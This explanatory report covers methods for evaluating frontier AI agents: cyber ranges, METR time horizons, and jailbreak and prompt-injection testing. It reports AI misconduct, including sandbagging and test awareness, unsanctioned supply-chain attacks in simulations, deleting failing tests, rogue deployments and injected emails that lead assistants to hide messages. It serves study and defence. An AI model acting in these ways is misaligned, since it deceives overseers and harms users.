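# Evaluating frontier AI models and agents: methods, reproducibility and the limits of outside testing

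## What is tested when an AI agent is evaluated, and by whom?

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a question or task, records what it does, and scores the result according to a rule. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, go through many such tests because nobody can yet inspect a trained network and tell what it will be able to do or how it will act. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Governments use them to track risks such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much of this testing now involves agents, which use software tools to work through a task over many steps.

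### A bug fix from start to finish

Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give a small example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent has to repair a login check that fails when the password field is empty.

An AI agent consists of a model and a program around it called the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text; it cannot open a file on its own. The harness sends it the task description and a list of tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. If the model outputs a request to read the files that handle logins, for example, the harness carries out the request and adds the contents to the model's next input. The harness also applies the model's edits, runs tests on request and returns any error messages. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the work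 is complete or reaches its token budget, the cap on how much text it may process (a token is a word or a piece of one). The files, programs and databases on which the agent can act form its environment. Evaluators usually put that environment in a sandbox, an isolated computing system, to contain any damage.

Safeguards can act at several points in this loop. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and run monitors that can stop an agent partway through a task. These safeguards can also interfere with harmless tasks. A request about bypassing a login looks a little like a request for help with hacking, and if a filter blocks it, the attempt fails even though the model could have made the repair.

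A run is one attempt at the task. Anthropic calls it a "trial". Evaluators do several runs because the same agent may succeed on one and fail on the next. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote, did and received. If the developer allows it, the transcript includes the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working out its answer.

A grader then decides whether the run counts as a success. Anthropic's example has several graders. Two automatic tests check that the program rejects an empty password and a missing one. Another check searches the security log for a record that the program blocked the attempt. Code-analysis tools look for faults, and a second language model grades the quality of the code against written criteria. Most real coding evaluations need only automatic tests and one such set of criteria. Automatic tests are cheap and consistent,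 but they may reject a sound solution that their author did not foresee. A language model is better at grading open-ended work, but its verdicts vary, and someone has to check them against the judgment of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

None of these graders relies on the agent's closing message, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A careful grader checks the final state of the environment, which Anthropic's engineers call the "outcome".

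### Why a question and an answer no longer suffice

In tests of earlier language models, the evaluator typed a prompt, the model answered, and a person or program scored the answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the company no longer considers this enough, because an agent's performance depends on its environment and harness as well as on the model. For example, a harness that retries failed actions may let a model finish a job that it never completes in a simpler harness.

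Task length also changes what a test has to measure. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task, it would finish a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time but a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success rate. Evaluators therefore also need to know how well an agent recovers, which they cannot observe in a test that ends after one answer.

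The steps an agent takes can matter as much as the result. An agent that issues a refund before checking the customer's identity has done something wrong even if the customer was entitled to the money. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends measuring both the result and the steps. It cautions that scoring whether an agent used its tools in the right order works if the agent must follow a fixed procedure, but would mislead if the agent is free to choose its own approach, because it may reach the goal in a way the evaluator never thought of. Anthropic reports one such case, in which its Opus 4.5 model failed a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for customer-service agents, after finding a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic says the model's solution would have left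 the customer better off.

### The model and the product built on it

People usually use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes a harness, safeguards and any data and settings a company has added. Language models' tendency to invent facts can show up differently depending on the system. In a general-purpose model, as Singapore AISI point out, it may lead to a false historical claim, while in a shop's customer-service chatbot it may lead to a refund policy that does not exist. If the chatbot can take actions, it may pay out the wrong refund or tell the customer that it has paid when it has not.

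A high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of whether any of this will happen, because the benchmark includes neither the shop's policies nor its payment system. To learn about the product, evaluators need to test it as its users encounter it, with the same tools, filters and stored memory. But a test of the finished product can miss an ability of the underlying model, since filters may block the requests that would have revealed it, and the next company to build on that model may choose different filters. A model's name alone therefore does not identify what an evaluator tested. A result means little without the exact system and test conditions, which OpenAI's playbook calls the "configuration".

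### Four kinds of claim

Evaluators run tests to support claims, and the claims are of four kinds. The login fault can illustrate all of them.

A capability claim is about what a system can do, such as whether the agent could find and repair the fault, or exploit it, given good tools, a generous budget and a skilled operator. Trying to draw out that strongest performance is called elicitation. A safeguard claim is about how well protections hold, for example when an attacker asks the finished product to break into the program through this fault and keeps trying new approaches. A claim about inclination, which researchers often call "propensity", is about what the agent does when nobody steers it towards misconduct. It might delete a failing test instead of repairing the code. A comparative claim is that one system does better than another on the same tasks, with the same scoring and budget.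 OpenAI's playbook covers capability, safeguards and comparison but leaves out inclination, because OpenAI thinks it is still unclear how the choice of harness affects such tests.

These claims need different and sometimes opposite test conditions, so evidence for one seldom settles another. An evaluator measuring capability removes obstacles, including the safeguards where the developer permits it, while an evaluator measuring safeguards leaves them on and attacks them. A test of inclination has to leave the agent a real choice, so heavy coaching towards the behaviour being tested would spoil the test.

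An agent's refusal to write an attack on the login check is therefore evidence only about its safeguards, and only against the wording the tester tried. The agent may still be fully able to write the attack for someone who gets around the refusal. An evaluator who counts such refusals as failures in a capability test will underestimate what the model can do.

An agent's ability to do something does not show how likely it is to do it. Any agent that can edit files can delete a failing test, but evaluators have to observe many runs to learn how often it does. In September 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. The result measures how often the model acted this way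 in one set of simulated situations. Measuring how well such attacks would work against a defended target requires a separate capability test.

A model's inclinations can also undermine a capability result, since it might hold back on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for this by creating a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of those samples, the reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, compared with 0 percent of samples without the threat. The correct answers are therefore evidence against sandbagging in that test, but weaker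 evidence about situations the model would not recognise as a test.

Testing models in a shared harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models themselves. However, the harness may suit one model badly, and the comparison doesn't show how well either model could perform with a harness built for it.

### Who runs the tests, and when

The developer's own teams are the first to test an agent. They can start while the model is still in training and continue through every change. Anthropic first tested Claude Code, its programming agent, on narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, and later added tests for subtler faults such as needlessly complicated code. Tasks that an agent once mostly failed can later serve as regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time and which developers use to detect when a change has broken something.

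Third-party evaluators mostly get involved shortly before a system is released. UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is probably the largest government tester whose finances are public, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading systems before and after release, and had examined more than 30 by December 2025.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In 2026 the center took the name on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its earlier work carries the old name. It concentrates on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and relies on voluntary agreements with companies.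 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under these agreements developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Capability tests need models in this condition. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

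METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Apollo Research, which ran the sandbagging test, has had access to reasoning traces in its evaluations of OpenAI models since GPT-5. Gray Swan, a security company, specialises in attacks on models and agents. It works for developers before they release a model and also runs public contests in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards.

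UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days. Manual testing, with new attacks and closer reading of individual runs, took one to two weeks. The deepest level took several weeks and could include studies of whether people do a task better with the model's help than without it. An alarming result at one level was meant to trigger the next. Because time is short before a release, the institute wrote and reviewed its tests in advance so that they could start as soon as the model arrived.

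Testing continues after a model is released. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The British institute also argued for new tests whenever a developer gives a released model new tools, or when someone else finds a better harness or a new way around safeguards. Such changes can make a capability result out of date even if the model itself stays the same.

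### From a test to an assessment

In the same early account, the institute judged the science too young for any test to certify a system as safe. A test covers certain tasks under certain conditions, while a decision about risk also depends on who will use the system, what protects against misuse and how the developer responds when something goes wrong. The glossary in OpenAI's playbook therefore distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is the wider judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may draw on documents, interviews and reviews of a company's procedures as well as test results.

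METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an assessment of companies rather than a single model. METR asked whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It tested the most capable internal models that the companies shared and combined the results with non-public information about how the companies use and monitor AI, findings from a trial attack on defences at Anthropic, and published literature. METR then sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond fairly closely to capability, inclination and safeguards. It used all three to conclude that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

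Incident records also provide evidence of what an agent did outside planned tests. METR investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessment can also start from a developer's own documents. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

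That review was part of a larger inquiry into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, staffing and computing data, and performance results for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers with the same model, harness and tasks could rerun an ordinary evaluation, but they cannot check this inquiry that way because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

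## How do evaluators measure what an agent can do?

A capability evaluation starts from a feared harm, because the harm determines which tasks are worth setting. OpenAI describes one such harm in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade how dangerous its models are. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

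Evaluators cannot let an agent attack a real bank to find out whether it could, so they set tasks that stand in for the harm. Much of the disagreement over capability results is about how well those tasks represent it.

### Choosing the tasks and timing the experts

UK AISI uses both short puzzles and large simulated networks to test how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. In the puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, evaluators hide a piece of text (the "flag") in a computer system that has a weakness. The agent can read the text only by finding and exploiting the weakness. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades difficulty by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for "apprentice" tasks to more than ten years for "expert" ones.

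A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. TechInformed describes "The Last Ones" as an imitation company network with 32 attack steps across four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must explore it, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far a failed attempt got. The designers deliberately made the network vulnerable, which guarantees a route to the database.

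Evaluators work out how long each task takes a human expert so that outsiders can understand the scores. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. It timed experts on a little over a third of its short tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

METR times people in a similar way for its software tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. The ordinary average would make the times about 25 percent longer, according to METR (2026). METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, though counting them would make the tasks look longer still. Everyone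 it times is new to the task. A programmer who already knew the code would finish sooner, so a "two-hour task" is closer to one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

### Building the sandbox, running the agent and grading it

The sandbox has to contain the agent while keeping the task realistic, and these aims can conflict. In one of its newer ranges, AISI turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the layers of virtual machines that made up the simulated network, so the agent faced an easier target than the designers wanted. Internet access poses a similar problem, since a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI limited that access and began to monitor runs live after agents in an earlier test acted against real people.

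METR first tries the model on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger scored set. If METR adjusted the harness on the scored tasks, the results would partly reflect how well the harness fitted those tasks. Agents also often get further with more tokens, so results depend on the token budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

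Grading a flag task is simple, since the agent either produces the right text or does not. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, but people still check some of the runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models and keyword searches pick out runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. METR also checks whether the agent ran out of tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day.

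Reading transcripts can change how evaluators interpret a failure. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, though someone who saw only the score might have assumed so. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

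The last step is to report the result with its conditions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

### What AISI's cyber tests found

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert-level flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over all its attempts.

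AISI later tested a newer snapshot (a fixed version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly the whole simulation, according to The Decoder. The range could still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but it was becoming less useful for comparing the strongest.

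AISI therefore built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from the hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research section. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received only that objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its earlier ranges.

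*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber test in all 12 completed runs. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, far longer than the five in the headline, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had disabled both models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe the capability of the models, not of the released products.

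These results come close to meeting the second part of OpenAI's "Critical" definition, which concerns a new attack on a hardened target by a model given only a broad goal. No score on The Last Ones could have provided such evidence, because its designers had planted the weaknesses.

### METR's time horizon

The best models soon finish a particular network and evaluators have to build another, so scores are hard to compare over several years. METR tries to get around this with a single scale for tasks of very different lengths. Its 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that an agent would succeed at half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them.

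METR plots each agent's success against the human time for each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so task length is measured in doublings. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

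An agent with a horizon of 4 hours and b = 0.6 has about a 77 percent chance of completing a 1-hour task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)). A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, which gives about 23 percent. The agent has an 80 percent chance on a task about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, because ln 4 divided by 0.6 is 2.31, so its 80 percent horizon is about 48 minutes.

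An agent with a "4-hour horizon" would fail about one time in five on tasks that take a person less than an hour. If the work required 99 percent reliability, the same curve would put the limit at a little over a minute. METR does not publish horizons for 99 percent reliability. Its note on limitations estimates that measuring one properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no broken tasks.

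A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. It does not mean that an agent can work unattended for that long, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50 percent chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

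The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

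The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at the longest tasks, the curve may flatten, and the estimated 80 percent horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task. METR's author would prefer a more flexible curve but says there were too few tasks to support one.

### When the tasks are too easy

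To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators need both shorter and longer tasks. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond most of the data, and evaluators have to rely on the fitted curve to estimate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

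The horizon estimate depends heavily on these few tasks, as a simplified calculation shows. If all 31 took exactly 8 hours and b stayed at 0.6, a model that solved 70 percent of them would have a horizon of about 21 hours, while one that solved 90 percent would have a horizon of about 101 hours. The second model would have solved about six more tasks than the first.

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. The top of this interval is more than six times the bottom, compared with about three times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model whose horizon of about an hour fell well inside the range of the tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.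 The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do long software tasks, but it does not reliably show whether the model's horizon was nearer two working days or a week.

AISI ran into the same problem. Only six of its short cyber tasks take 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. It keeps the low limit to compare models over time, and accepts that the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

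The long-run trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. If METR had misjudged every task length by the same factor, every horizon would be off by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error confined to the longest tasks, most of which nobody has timed, would distort the recent trend.

METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

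### From a task score to real danger

The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests need to include active defenders, partly because agents may soon solve nearly all tests without them.

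Zero Energy only partly closes this gap. Its machines had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. The attack typically took 15 hours or more, so a security team might well have noticed and stopped it. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. Zorz reports that a fault in its router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, the result could also be an underestimate, because a better harness, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent might have improved it.

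Tests on real products avoid some of these artificial conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but it solved none in the top tier, "Elite". The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The failure on every Elite challenge is also a reason not to treat the perfect record on Zero Energy as evidence that the model can break into any system.

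METR's measurements may also be a poor guide to how agents would do in most jobs, because its tasks have to be clean enough for a program to score. In most jobs, people have to deal with colleagues, use knowledge that nobody has written down and decide what would count as a good result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Training may widen the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work, because developers can turn almost any task that a program can score into a training exercise, which gives models a great deal of practice at the kind of work that fills benchmarks.

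In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what the older tasks leave out by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) describes a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* When the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, none of the models met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

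How much this omission matters depends on the harm. If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, it matters a great deal, because choosing a promising question is a large part of the work and no program can score the choice. It matters less for breaking into a network, where the agent can check for itself whether a stolen password works. But an attacker also has to choose a victim, stay hidden and use what they steal, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy scores any of that.

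## How do evaluators test whether an agent can be attacked or misused?

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for Zero Energy, but most customers get the models with those safeguards on. Besides testing what a model can do, evaluators attack the finished system to try to find out how hard it is to get dangerous help from it or to turn someone else's agent against them.

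### The hostile user and the hostile outsider

In a misuse test, the attacker is the user, who controls every message and can invent a cover story, split a forbidden job into innocent-looking parts, or start again after a refusal. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's protections. The most serious jailbreaks are universal, meaning they work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. An attack succeeds if the agent's answer would be of real use in causing the harm, so a garbled or empty answer does not count.

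In a hijacking test, the user is honest and the attacker is an outsider who never talks to the agent. The attacker controls only some of the material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file, and hides instructions in it. This is called indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that it works because an agent usually receives its trusted instructions and the material it has fetched as one combined input. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds if the assistant does so. In some tests, it counts as a success only if the assistant's reply also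 gives the user no hint that anything went wrong.

A filter for harmful content might catch a request for attack code, but it is unlikely to catch the attack in the email example, because marking a message as read is harmless in itself and wrong only because the user did not ask for it. Protection against hijacking therefore depends more on training the model to ignore instructions in the material it fetches, asking the user before important actions, and limiting what the agent can do.

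Evaluators also have to decide which protections to leave on. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the safeguards it uses in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model reads them and blocks high-risk answers. In a deliberately difficult test, this system caught 80.6 percent of the cyber cases it should have caught. Testing the model alone therefore makes the product look easier to misuse than it is. But results from testing the whole product may not apply to every customer, because OpenAI uses stricter settings for accounts it considers risky, and protections can differ between the product and the developer interface.

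A system that refused everything would pass any misuse test, so evaluators also include harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra also allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, down from 99 percent.

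### A fixed set of attacks in nine languages

The simplest way to test for both threats is to give every agent the same prepared tasks and attacks. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission did this in a joint exercise, which AISI wrote about in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report, covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

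The fraud and leakage tests used three situations. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, an honest user's task led the agent to a file or web page containing planted instructions to send away private data or money. In the third, there was no attack, but the task carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as a password in a batch of tweets. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Averaged across languages, the larger model passed about 46 percent of tasks and the smaller one about 23 percent.

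Not every failure behind these low pass rates involved harm. Graders also failed agents that refused a harmless task and, in the third situation, agents that could not work their tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, so a more capable agent could score better without being any safer.

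The exercise found no consistent pattern across languages. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks run once each, chance alone can move a pass rate of 40 percent by about 8 points in either direction, so the data could not have supported a fine ranking of the languages. The exercise showed more clearly how translation can distort results. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool fails and the agent appears to be at fault. The institutes concluded that people have to check such translations, because machine translation misses these links.

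Grading was also difficult. Two language models graded the runs alongside human annotators. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The model graders were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a harmful job and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators marked a failure but some model graders marked a pass. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another on questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the runs start.

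Some attacks were too artificial to test much. Agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as if it were ordinary text from a web page. This would count as resistance, though a better-written attack might have worked. Most of the exercise's tasks came from public benchmarks, and nobody had tailored the attacks to the two models.

### When the attacker studies the defence

A CAISI experiment from January 2025 shows how much tailoring attacks to a model can matter. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, travel, chat and banking. The strongest of the standard attacks hijacked the agent 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) from CAISI and the British institute then studied the model and wrote new attacks for it. They developed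 these attacks on one sample of office tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, where the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, which they weren't designed for.

A developer can train a model to resist published attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, which a real attacker could still exploit with a different approach. Zou (2025) therefore argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security.

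A fixed set of prompts can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak sets from prompts that attacker models wrote and that got past earlier GPT models. Older models are bound to do badly on such prompts, so part of the difference may come from how OpenAI collected them. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce Astra's training data, so that Astra could not do well merely by having learned the patterns in one attacker model's prompts.

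Automated search removes some of these weaknesses because the attacks change in response to the defence. A program generates attacks, checks which ones get further and builds on those. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100-equivalent chips to do this for GPT-5.6. It then tested the best universal jailbreak on the CyberGym cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak had hardly reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0 percent. That figure fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but the result applies only to that attack.

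### Opening the attack to the public

Public competitions bring in attackers whom the developer did not choose. Dziemian and colleagues describe the latest one with a full published analysis, which Gray Swan ran with AISI, CAISI and several developers. In it, 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, the participant could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which harmful action to cause, and wrote the text for one spot in an email, file or web page. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked that the agent's final reply showed no sign of the attack. The platform hid the models' names so that participants would not all attack the same one.

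Participants successfully attacked every model. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, but participants could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000. As a share of submissions, the overall success rate would be about 13 percent. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios.

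The organisers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Developers will therefore learn little from testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones. Participants' skill also varied widely. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, which presented the whole interaction as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

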